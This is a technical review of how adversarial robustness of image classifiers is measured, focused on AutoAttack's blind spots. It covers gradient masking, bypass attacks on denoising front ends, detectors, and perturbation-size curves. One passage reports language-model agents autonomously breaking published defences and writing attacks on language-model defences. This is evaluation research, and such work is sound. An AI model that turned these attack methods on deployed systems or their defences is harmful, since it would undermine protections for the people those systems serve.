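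Fenaux and Kerschbaum suggest that transfer attacks may be easier than people thought, even against defended CIFAR-10 networks. One such attack produced an average error rate of 42.5% on five defended networks, calculated from their figures for each network (they print the average as 47.52%). It is misleading to compare this with the average of about 42% that two attacks using the weights produced on other defended networks, because four of the five networks in the transfer test used a different kind of defence. On the fifth, trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, the transfer attack raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. AutoAttack, which has the weights, raised the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' network to about 56%. The two networks may not be identical, but that would hardly explain a gap of 34 points.

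*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found an even larger effect on ImageNet. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded 87.39% of the time on an undefended network and 2.17% on an adversarially trained one by Salman and colleagues. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's compilation, an attack that used the weights raised the error rates of three of Salman and colleagues' networks by 27 to 29 percentage points. Knowing the weights therefore seems to help an attacker little against an undefended network but a great deal against an adversarially trained one.

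An attacker who knows how the defender trained the model can make up some of the difference. When Djilani and colleagues used robust networks as substitutes, the success rate of transfer attacks rose by 6.49 percentage points on average. One attack's success rate against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. They also found that defences that did well against AutoAttack resisted black-box attacks better, so AutoAttack scores are a useful guide to black-box robustness even though they exaggerate the danger from black-box attacks.

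Miller and colleagues report how much an attacker gains from knowing about an extra defence, a detector that rejects suspicious images. They count an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector fails to reject it. On CIFAR-10, the best success rate was about 13% for an attacker who knew the classifier but not the detector, and about 25% for one who knew both. They consider full knowledge of a detector unrealistic without an insider's help, but accept that an attacker may know the classifier well. Their objection to white-box testing therefore mostly doesn't apply to AutoAttack, which normally tests a classifier on its own.

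All these figures measure what existing attacks can do with the information, which may be less than the information makes possible. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack for an attacker who sees only the top class and its score. The adapted version beat the previous best attack for that setting, but mostly did worse than an attack that sees only the top class. Seeing the score as well can't make the task harder, so the result reflects how little work researchers have done on attacks for that setting.

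### Attackers with few queries or only labels

Many real services reveal less than AutoAttack assumes. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, define three more restricted attackers and design an attack for each:

- The query-limited attacker sees all the class probabilities but can submit only so many images. The attack adds random noise to the image, estimates the gradient from the way the probabilities change, and then follows that gradient as PGD would.
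- The partial-information attacker sees probabilities or scores only for the top few classes. The attack starts from an image of the class it wants the model to report, and gradually blends in the original image while keeping that class among the top answers.
- The label-only attacker sees no scores. The attack replaces them with an estimate: it adds random noise to the image many times and records how high the wanted class ranks on average.

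Ilyas and colleagues tested the attacks on an undefended ImageNet network with an l-infinity limit of 0.05, or about 13/255. Each attack had to make the network give one particular wrong answer, chosen at random. In the partial-information and label-only tests, the attacker saw only the top class. The last column uses the price they quote for one commercial service, $2.40 per 1,000 queries.

| Attacker | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
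|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Partial information | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Hiding the scores barely lowered the success rate, but an attack then needed more than 200 times as many queries. A service with a strict query limit might therefore be safe from the label-only attack even if its model has no robustness. The query counts in the table are not a lower limit, because newer attacks need fewer queries and an attacker who would accept any wrong answer has an easier task.

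AutoAttack can't measure how much protection such restrictions give, since even Square Attack needs the model's scores. AutoAttack's result approximates how the model would do if secrecy failed completely. To measure how a service would do while its details stay secret, an evaluator has to limit the attack to the outputs and number of queries a real user would get.

In theory the two results could differ greatly. Głuch and Urbanke ask how many queries an attacker needs to cause half the errors that a fully informed attacker could cause. For a simple classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, they construct a task in which that number grows in proportion to the size of the training set. Such a model could be weak against someone who knows it completely but take many queries to attack from outside. They prove this for simple artificial tasks and suspect that neural networks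 may be far less secure against attackers with limited queries.

### What separate figures would settle

Researchers measure an attack's success in several ways, and some of the disagreement comes from mixing them up. The table applies six of these measures to the invented test of 1,000 images.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy, as AutoAttack reports it | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
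| Accuracy against an interceptor without labels | 640 / 1,000 | 64% |
| Success rate on images the model first got right | 300 / 900 | 33.3% |
| Share of all answers that the attack changes | 370 / 1,000 | 37% |
| Share of all answers that are wrong under attack | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |

Djilani and colleagues use the share of answers that the attack changes, because robust accuracy depends on both the model's accuracy without an attack and its resistance to one. Their measure requires no true labels, but it counts an attack that corrects a mistake as a success. Fenaux and Kerschbaum say that using the share of wrong answers rewards attacks on models that were already poor. They propose subtracting the square of the clean error rate from the square of the error rate under attack, which gives 0.4² − 0.1² = 0.15 in the example. This score is useful for comparing attacks, but it has no direct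 meaning as a probability.

A simpler solution is to report clean accuracy C next to the success rate S on images that the model first got right. Robust accuracy follows from the two:

R = C(1 − S).

Croce and Hein already report both clean and robust accuracy, as does RobustBench, so readers can calculate S themselves. For RobustBench's leading networks, S is 21.3% on CIFAR-10 and 43.3% on CIFAR-100 under the l-infinity limit of 8/255, and 24.1% on ImageNet at 4/255. The ImageNet leader's robust accuracy is 14 points lower than the CIFAR-10 leader's, mostly because it misclassifies more images before any attack. The attack succeeds on a similar share of the images that each network first classified correctly.

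The success rate shouldn't replace robust accuracy, because it can be lower for a model that misclassifies difficult images before the attack begins. Suppose model A has 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy, and model B has 70% and 58%. The attack succeeds on 33.3% of the images that A initially classifies correctly but only 17.1% of those that B initially classifies correctly, although A is more accurate both with and without an attack.

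Reporting both figures lets readers decide whether to blame the attacker for mistakes that the model would have made anyway. It also lets them weigh the figures by how often they expect an attack. Goodfellow, who was one of Gilmer's co-authors, argues in a separate part of their paper that it is usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker is ever present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. If a share q of inputs comes from an attacker, the model's overall accuracy is

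(1 − q)C + qR.

By this measure, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leader overtakes the ordinary network in the earlier table once about 1.5% of inputs come from an attacker. Mądry and colleagues' network, which has lower clean accuracy, overtakes it at about 15%. The calculation assumes that the attacker alters random images and doesn't keep submitting one image that the network is known to misclassify.

The two figures don't show how the model would perform against an interceptor who doesn't know the correct labels, because AutoAttack never attacks images that the model misclassifies. An evaluator would have to attack those images too, using the model's own answer as the label, and count how many the model then classifies correctly. For the CIFAR-10 leader, this would add 632 images and at most about 6 million passes, less than a tenth of the computation in the full test.

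The number of corrections could matter a great deal for models that misclassify many unaltered inputs. If the attack corrected 40% of each model's original mistakes, an interceptor who altered every input would leave model A with 64% accuracy and model B with 70%, the same accuracy B had without an attack.

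## When does AutoAttack report robustness that is not there?

AutoAttack overestimates robustness most when gradients give its three gradient attacks no useful direction and Square Attack can't find the adversarial examples they miss. The error seems to be small on ordinary adversarially trained networks, often below one percentage point. On some other defences it is tens of points, and on one randomised defence it was more than 70.

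### A network whose output jumps

The best-known case is k-winners-take-all, the defence by Xiao and colleagues on which FAB did not break a single image. In most image networks, a unit passes on its value if the value is positive. K-winners-take-all instead keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are largest, making the network's output jump.

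Suppose k is 1 and a layer has two units, with values of 3.01 and 3.00. The first unit's value adds to the correct logit and the second's subtracts from it. The layer keeps only the largest value, so it adds 3.01. If the attacker lowers the first value by 0.02, the second becomes the largest and the layer subtracts 3.00 instead. The gradient at the original image depends only on the first unit, so it does not reflect this drop.

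Square Attack is less affected, but its result on this defence depends heavily on how long it runs. The table combines AutoAttack's score with results from three stronger attacks, two of them reported by Croce and Hein and by Croce and colleagues.

| Attack | Most passes per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, standard version | 9,727 | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, 10 restarts of 10,000 queries | 100,000 | 8.0% (500 images) |
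| Square Attack, 30 restarts of 5,000 queries | 150,000 | 7.40% |
| PGD with smoothed gradients | about 2 million | 0.16% (a similar network) |

In the last attack, Tramèr and colleagues made 20,000 slightly altered copies of the current image at each of 100 steps and used the differences in the network's output to estimate its average slope nearby. Averaging smooths over the jumps, much as averaging gradients smooths over the noise in a randomised model. The attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with k-winners-take-all from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adding k-winners-take-all made the network less robust than adversarial training alone would have.

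AutoAttack was still useful here, because its score of 18.50% was enough to reject the 52.4% that Xiao and colleagues had reported. But it would be a mistake to treat 18.50% as the defense's true robust accuracy.

### A front end that spoils the gradient

In k-winners-take-all, the component that breaks the gradient is easy to identify. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced a similar failure with components that look harmless. They placed a small denoising network (the front end) before an ordinary classifier (the backbone), froze the backbone, and trained the front end on adversarial examples from PGD. Training lasted at most one pass through the data, with a learning rate of around one millionth.

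The trained front end returns almost exactly the image it receives, so clean accuracy hardly changes. All its operations have usable derivatives, and it has a skip connection, which carries the input straight to the output and normally helps gradients pass through. Yet gradient attacks mostly fail. On a CIFAR-10 network with 91% clean accuracy, accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts was 0% without the front end and 88% with it. Under APGD and FAB together, accuracy with the front end was 75%.

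Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults and found none. One possible explanation is how the front end was trained. It can lower its loss on PGD's examples either by removing the alterations or by making PGD step in the wrong direction, and the second may be easier to learn in such a short run.

Square Attack lowered the same network's accuracy to 1%, so the standard version of AutoAttack would have shown that it was not robust. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such networks into a randomised ensemble, which picks one of the three at random each time it classifies an image or computes a gradient. They attacked the ensemble with Square Attack and with APGD using averaged gradients. The next table compares their best ensembles with the RobustBench leaders of the time.

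| Dataset | Leader under AutoAttack | Ensemble under AutoAttack | Ensemble when the attack bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 74% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 54% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 59.6% | 63% | 0% |

The ensemble scores come from only 500 images for the CIFAR datasets and 200 for ImageNet. Sampling error could account for the small leads on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not for the fall to 5% or less.

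The front end barely changes the image, so the attacker can bypass it by running PGD with gradients from the backbone alone and testing the resulting images on the complete model. Boytsov and colleagues needed only ten steps and five restarts, or 50 gradient steps per image, while AutoAttack takes up to 1,900. Their attack succeeded because it used knowledge of how the defence works.

### Adversarial training makes the error larger

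The front end can hide even more when the backbone has some real robustness. Boytsov and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with backbones adversarially trained at three values of ε, and attacked them all at 8/255. This time they bypassed the front end by running APGD on the backbone alone and submitting the altered images to the full model.

| Training ε | Model | Clean accuracy | After the gradient attacks | After Square Attack too | Bypassing the front end |
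|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Single | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| 2/255 | Ensemble | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | Single | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| 4/255 | Ensemble | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | Single | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| 8/255 | Ensemble | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The largest error is on the first ensemble, which keeps 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% when the attack bypasses the front end. Square Attack broke about half the images on the corresponding single model but hardly any on the ensemble. The attack keeps a coloured square if the margin falls, and with an ensemble the margin may have fallen only because a different network produced the output.

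The single models matter more for RobustBench because they appear to meet all its technical rules, including the ban on randomised models. The third scores 60.8%, about the same as the best CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 evaluation, but its true robust accuracy is at most about 44%.

AutoAttack makes large errors when a defense combines randomness with masked gradients, but randomness alone doesn't defeat it. Boytsov and colleagues also built randomized ensembles of three networks with different architectures and no front ends. AutoAttack left these with 29%, 42% and 47% accuracy, slightly below the average accuracy of their members under PGD. Ordinary PGD on the whole ensemble, without averaged gradients, left about 65%.

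A model can also be random by accident. In PyTorch, a common library for building neural networks, some networks switch off units at random while in training mode. If a developer forgets to turn this mode off before testing, the model behaves much like a randomised ensemble.

### Defences that clean the image with a diffusion model

Diffusion-based purification defences, such as DiffPure, use a diffusion model to remove noise from the image in many small steps before the classifier receives it. This process involves randomness and a long computation that is hard to differentiate.

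A gradient attack has to trace the effect of each pixel back through all the cleaning steps. Doing this exactly takes a lot of memory, so evaluators have often used approximations. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, describes work by Kassis and colleagues that found errors in the gradients used in earlier evaluations. With correct gradients and enough random trials, the defence's robustness collapsed, including in versions that clean the image several times and take a majority vote. A second group reached the same conclusion using the DiffHammer testing framework.

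AutoAttack's "rand" version averages 20 gradients. This reduces random variation, but if the gradient approximation consistently points the wrong way, the average will too.

A single run can also miss an altered image that the defence misclassifies only occasionally. Talluri recommends at least 50 runs. If the defence misclassifies an image in 5% of runs, 50 runs will include at least one mistake 92% of the time. Whether one mistake in 50 should count as a break depends on whether the attacker can retry.

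### What adaptive attacks do that a fixed set cannot

AutoAttack treats every classifier as a function that turns an image into logits. An adaptive attack can change the function it attacks, the objective and the search method. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on thirteen defences from leading conferences. For each one, they read the paper and the code, listed possible reasons why the original evaluation might have failed, and tested those reasons with attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent. The table describes five of the thirteen.

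| Defence | How it works | What the attack changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Odds are Odd | Rejects images whose logits react unusually to added noise | Copied the logits of a clean image from another class | 17% accuracy, or 0% with averaging over the noise |
| Generative classifiers | Combine four loss terms per class and reject unusual scores | Attacked the one term with a strong influence, and imitated clean scores | 1% accuracy |
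| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the image before classifying it | Attacked the compression and the classifier as one function | Median of 14.8 pixels changed, against 15 with no defence |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | Trains the network to output a fixed vector for each class | Used the distance to those vectors as the loss | Under 0.5% accuracy |
| Error-correcting codes | Takes a majority vote of many two-class networks | Removed steps that made gradients unreliable, and tried several target classes | 5% accuracy |

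The first defence shows why a standard attack's goal may be wrong. The detector adds noise to an image and checks how much the logits move. Some standard attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where noise easily restores the original answer. PGD tends to go so far that the answer becomes more stable than a clean image's. Both look suspicious to the detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a clean image x\* from another class and altered the input x′ to minimise

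‖z(x′) − z(x\*)‖²,

where z is the vector of logits. The altered image then reacts to noise much as a clean one does. AutoAttack's losses have no term for a detector, so running it on the classifier alone wouldn't measure how many altered images get past the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. If a loss isn't consistent, even a perfect search for its maximum may end at an image the defence handles correctly. AutoAttack's automatic step sizes can't fix this, because they improve the search without changing the loss.

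The fourth defence, the network by Pang and colleagues whose accuracy AutoAttack reduced to 0.00%, didn't require a tailored attack. The DLR loss worked about as well as a loss designed for that network. AutoAttack seems to do well when the main problem is a poor loss or step size, but badly when the attacker has to remove a component or satisfy a second condition.

Adaptive attacks can fail too. The inventors of the thirteen defences had often reused an attack that had broken an older defence, without adapting it to their own. Some had also combined their defence with adversarial training, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. Training on examples from an attack that can't find a model's real weaknesses won't remove those weaknesses.

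### Automating the search

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues challenged Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Their program builds an attack for each defence by combining parts, including attack algorithms with adjustable settings, loss functions, and changes to the network such as removing a layer. It tries different combinations and keeps the ones that work best.

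They tested it on 24 defences. On ten of them, it found attacks that produced 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On most of the others, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack and typically twice as fast. Many tailored attacks therefore seem to be new combinations of known parts. A program like this can't find an attack that needs a part its designers left out, and the score it gives a defence depends on the search as well as the defence.

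Language models can write new parts for an attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether agents built on these models could break defences without human help. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. They could run the code from only 46 of the papers, which gave them 51 implementations, and they added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

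An agent receives the defence's code, a working version of the model, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can alter them. It can also receive the paper, but this didn't help in early experiments. The agent succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The most effective agent design split the work into four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in the first round, and the table shows how many of the 51 real implementations it got through at each step.

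| Step | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the model on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the whole computation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Extend it to an iterative attack | 11 |

The agent failed on 29 implementations before attacking anything, 20 of them at the first step. No model broke any of the 16 implementations that use an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Other failures were more like AutoAttack's own. In one case the agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the input pixels, a valid calculation but useless for an attack. When gradients existed but didn't help the attack, the agents never found the right fix.

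In the first round, the best model on real implementations broke 21% of them, and a different model broke 75% of the simplified ones. In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations and 79% of the simplified ones. Several agents together broke 37% and 87%. These models are from 2025, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

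Breaking a defence by this measure doesn't show that an agent did better than AutoAttack. On k-winners-take-all, for example, AutoAttack also cut accuracy to well below half its clean value, from 79.28% to 18.50%. But agents can do things AutoAttack can't, such as reading the code and rewriting a component that has no usable derivative. In the first round, their attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in model fees.

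The idea has since spread to language model defences. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents wrote attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones, and proposes agent-written attacks as the minimum test for any new defence.

### Warnings and their limits

AutoAttack's code prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of k-winners-take-all, a defence where Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than ten points. RobustBench marks entries that trigger this warning, and in 2021 the only one was Xiao and colleagues' network. The code also warns if a model appears to be randomised or to break one of RobustBench's other technical rules.

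The warning would appear for all three of Boytsov and colleagues' single models, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by 22 to 51 points. It would probably also appear for some sound models, so it is a reason to look more closely but not evidence that the score is badly wrong. On the MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues, Square Attack left 93.97% accuracy and the best gradient attack left 94.88%, yet the proven lower bound shows that AutoAttack's final score was at most 0.64 points too high.

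A more serious weakness is that the warning depends on Square Attack succeeding. If a defence stops all four attacks, AutoAttack reports a high score without this warning. The "rand" version doesn't run Square Attack, so it can't give the warning. For a randomised model, the standard version prints a message recommending a switch to "rand", though Boytsov and colleagues call the message easy to miss. Switching removes Square Attack, the only one of the four attacks that doesn't need gradients.

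Other checks examine the gradient attacks directly. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) proposes six automatic tests, each with a suggested fix for the failure it detects. For example, one detects missing gradients, and another detects attacks that stopped while the loss was still improving. The tests can find known kinds of failure, but passing all six doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

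Talluri reports that when another automatic check flagged gradient masking, it was right 92% of the time, so 8% of its flags were false alarms. The figure doesn't measure how many masked models the check missed, which is the more dangerous error.

An implausibly high score can also show that a defence's robustness is not real. The error-correcting codes defence reached nearly 40% accuracy in its inventors' own tests at an l-infinity limit of 0.5. No classifier can do better than guessing at that limit, and guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10%. The networks with front ends also kept some accuracy even at a limit of 1, which lets the attacker replace the whole image.

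RobustBench has corrected some scores by accepting results from outsiders who ran stronger attacks, but this works only if someone tries to attack the model. Readers can't tell from the two figures on the leaderboard whether a defence has survived several attempts to break it or nobody has tried.

### The case for keeping a fixed test

Defenders of AutoAttack reply that adaptive attacks can't produce a fair ranking. Croce and colleagues argue that such attacks take a lot of time and that nobody can standardise them for unusual defences. The result also depends on the attacker's skill and effort. The k-winners-take-all defence scored 18.50%, 8.0%, 7.40% or close to zero, depending on who attacked it and how. If a leaderboard mixed such results, a defence could rank highly because its attacker gave up early. Despite their findings, Boytsov and colleagues also consider automatic evaluation a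 useful baseline.

This is a good argument for ranking similar networks. If AutoAttack overestimates each network's robust accuracy by a few tenths of a point, their order will usually be right. But the comparison can be unfair when the errors differ. Under AutoAttack, the single model with a front end and a backbone trained at 8/255 would rank slightly above Carmon and colleagues' network, at 60.8% to 59.53%. When the attack bypasses the front end, the model's accuracy is 43.6%, far below the other network's score under any of the stronger attacks researchers have tried on it.

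Developers can also optimise against a fixed test, even without intending to. If they try many designs and keep the one with the highest AutoAttack score, they may select one that defeats the attacks instead of one that resists alterations. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this risk and welcome adaptive attacks partly because of it. Boytsov and colleagues' training recipe masked gradients on every dataset and type of network they tried, which suggests this could easily happen.

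Researchers can keep AutoAttack's score for comparison and add an attack aimed at whatever is new in their defence. The added attack need not take much compute. Boytsov and colleagues' first bypass attack took 50 gradient steps per image, less than 3% of the number AutoAttack may take.

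## What does a score at one perturbation size leave out?

A score at one perturbation size, or epsilon, doesn't measure how a model would do against smaller or larger changes. Some researchers also say that AutoAttack's usual limit of 8/255 allows changes too obvious for a real attacker to use. Others want to replace the single score with a curve that shows the score at every epsilon.

### Are changes of 8/255 too easy to detect?

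Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (December 2021) that AutoAttack would rarely succeed in practice at 8/255, because even a simple detector catches nearly all its altered images. They also argue that results on small images don't carry over to larger ones, because gradient attacks become easier to detect as resolution rises. The abstract of the latest version, from February 2024, adds that human observers can spot the changes.

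Lorenz and colleagues attacked a WideResNet-28-10 that had no adversarial training. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32, 64 and 128 pixels, and celebrity faces at the same sizes. Their detector comes from *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021). It uses a Fourier transform to measure how strongly coarse and fine patterns appear in an image, and a simple classifier trained on those measurements tells altered images from unaltered ones. One version uses only the image, while the other uses the network's feature maps, which are its intermediate outputs.

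The attacker's success rate under detection is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of altered images that the detector misses. The table gives this figure for a detector with a random forest classifier.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, image only | CIFAR-10, feature maps | ImageNet at 128 pixels, image only | ImageNet at 128 pixels, feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
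| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 47.0% | 51.7% | 46.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 42.7% | 40.7% | 41.3% | 53.3% |

Random guessing would miss half the altered images, so this detector does little better than guessing against the last two attacks. The results also support the claim about resolution, at least at 8/255, where the image-only detector missed 11.0% of AutoAttack's images on ImageNet at 32 pixels, 4.3% at 64 and 0.7% at 128.

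The size of the change seems to affect detection more than the choice of attack does. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change that works, while AutoAttack may use the largest change allowed. When Lorenz and colleagues lowered that limit on the 128-pixel ImageNet pictures, AutoAttack still fooled the network on at least 98% of images, but the detector missed many more of them.

| Epsilon | Undetected successes, image only | Undetected successes, feature maps |
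|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 4/255 | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| 2/255 | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| 1/255 | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.5/255 | 44.3% | 13.8% |

At 1/255 the image-only detector performed close to chance at all three resolutions. An attacker can use such small changes because the attacked network has no defence. If a network withstands them, the attacker needs larger ones, whichever attack they choose. The experiment therefore doesn't show that attacks on RobustBench's networks could succeed with changes too small to detect.

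The success rate under detection also doesn't count false alarms. Judging from the published detection scores, the image-only detector wrongly flagged about 8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and a third of unaltered 128-pixel ImageNet images. The feature-map version wrongly flagged about 6% and 3%, respectively.

### Attacking the detector

The attacks in these experiments were not designed to fool the detector. But a detector is part of the defence, and an attacker who knows about it can try to fool both it and the classifier, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they attacked the defence from "The Odds are Odd".

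Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason for doubt. Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε, so that for every point within ε of an image x it either gives the right answer or rejects the input. Tramèr proves that anyone could use it to build a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input, which may lie up to ε/2 from x. If the detector accepts the input, use its answer.
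2. If it rejects the input, search for any point within ε/2 of the input that it accepts, and use the answer for that point.

The search always finds a point, because x itself is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is at most ε from x, so the answer is right. The proof gives a way to check claims about detectors against the better-tested results for classifiers, though the search would take far too long on a real network to be a practical defence.

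Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claimed results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the claimed 75% robust accuracy at an l2 limit of 2.9 implied a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

The same check casts doubt on the detector that Lorenz and colleagues used. Tramèr estimates a detector's robust error by adding its miss rate, its false alarm rate and the classifier's clean error. Lorenz and colleagues report clean accuracies of 66% and 77% for their ImageNet networks. Even with the lower figure, the feature-map detector would have about 62% robust accuracy at 8/255, which implies a classifier with 62% robust accuracy at 4/255. RobustBench's ImageNet leader has 59.68% at 4/255, though on larger images.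 An undefended network with a random forest attached is unlikely to beat that, so an attack aimed at the detector would probably succeed.

A detector can pass this check and still be weak. "The Odds are Odd" claimed 66% at 8/255, below the best classifier's 79% at 4/255, but Tramèr and colleagues broke its detector.

### Is 8/255 still a small change?

The detector experiments leave open whether 8/255 is a sensible limit, and there is evidence that changes of this size can alter the right answer on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that their leading network got wrong, and the people misclassified many of them too. They call such images invalid and want attacks to take validity into account. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) similarly reports that when attacks within 8/255 succeed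 against another defence, the changes often match what a person would see as the new class.

People also notice larger changes more often. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) found that people almost always missed the smallest alterations but noticed stronger ones fairly consistently. They conclude that robustness at small epsilons deserves more attention, and they test their own models with AutoAttack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

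Some researchers still give the 2021 objection as a reason to avoid AutoAttack. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Beyond Accuracy*, which compares 326 ImageNet models using the fast gradient sign method and PGD instead. They also found AutoAttack too strong for their purposes, because it reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%.

When Hesse and colleagues repeated their analysis with AutoAttack, almost none of their conclusions changed, but one comparison suggests that the older, weaker attacks had given a misleading result. Under those attacks, models trained with a 600-epoch recipe kept 47% of their clean accuracy and ordinarily trained models kept 12%. Under AutoAttack the figures were 5% and 3%. Adversarially trained models kept more of their accuracy under AutoAttack (68%) than under the older attacks (52%), so AutoAttack was not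 harsher on every model. The long recipe probably made adversarial examples harder to find without removing many of them.

The evidence against 8/255 is therefore a reason to test smaller limits as well, and a poor reason to use weaker attacks.

### From a point to a curve

Each image has a smallest change that makes the model answer wrongly. If d(x) is the size of that change for image x, robust accuracy at epsilon is the share of images for which d(x) is larger than epsilon:

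ρ(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε.

The curve starts at clean accuracy, where ε is 0, and never rises. Two models' curves can cross. Suppose the smallest successful changes to five images are 0, 3, 6, 10 and 14 pixel levels for model A, and 0, 0, 9, 9 and 9 for model B, where 0 means the model was already wrong.

| Epsilon | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80% | 60% |
| 8/255 | 40% | 60% |
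| 12/255 | 20% | 0% |

A test at 8/255 alone would favour model B, although model A does better against both smaller and larger changes.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting accuracy against perturbation size, epsilon. AutoAttack has to be run again at each epsilon to produce this curve. A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB, searches for the smallest successful change to each image, so a single run estimates the whole curve.

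*Adversarial Frontiers*, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues published in July 2026, proposes replacing AutoAttack with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. Their pool has seven such attacks, including a new version of APGD that adjusts epsilon, the limit on the size of the change, as it runs. It first sets epsilon to the distance to the decision boundary, which it estimates from the gradient. After a success it lowers epsilon towards the smallest successful change, and after a failure it raises epsilon.

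### How close an attack comes to the best known result

Each estimated curve is only an upper bound on the true one. To compare attacks, Scionis and colleagues use a measure from AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks attacks instead of defences. The first step is to take the smallest successful change that any attack in the pool found for each image. The sizes of these changes give a curve called the attack frontier, which is the lowest estimate of robust accuracy that the pool can give.

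The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) measures how close one attack's curve comes to the frontier:

AOI = ( C·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve ) / ( C·ε₀ − area under the frontier ),

where C is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the epsilon at which the frontier reaches zero. Both areas run from 0 to ε₀. An attack that never succeeded would leave a rectangle with area C·ε₀ and score 0, and an attack that matched the frontier everywhere would score 1. For example, let C be 0.9 and ε₀ be 20 pixel levels, so the rectangle's area is 18. If the area under the frontier is 8 and the area under the attack's curve is 9, the index is (18 − 9)/(18 − 8), or 0.9.

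AttackBench gives every attack the same number of passes and averages the index over several models. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, summarises its results for 102 attacks on nine networks. Different implementations of the same attack gave very different results. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, so an evaluator who picked the wrong library could greatly overestimate robustness.

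The index depends on which attacks are in the pool. If they all miss the same adversarial examples, the frontier is too high, and an attack can score 1 while still overestimating robustness.

### Spending a fixed number of queries

AttackBench scores attacks one at a time, but attacks that fail on different images can do better together. Scionis and colleagues choose a combination with a greedy procedure, much as AutoAE does at a single epsilon. The user sets a total number of passes per image. At each stage, the program considers giving any attack a larger allowance, in steps of 100 passes up to 1,000 per run, and chooses the change with the largest

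( new average AOI − old average AOI ) / extra passes.

It stops when the total runs out or no change raises the index. The choices include restarts from random points and runs aimed at one of the nine most likely wrong classes.

The researchers chose the ensembles using 17 defended networks and saved them at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes. Under l-infinity, the smallest ensemble runs an attack called Fast Minimum-Norm for 800 passes, the new APGD with cross-entropy for 800 and the new APGD with DLR for 2,400. Each larger ensemble extends the one before, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 passes and continue the same run later.

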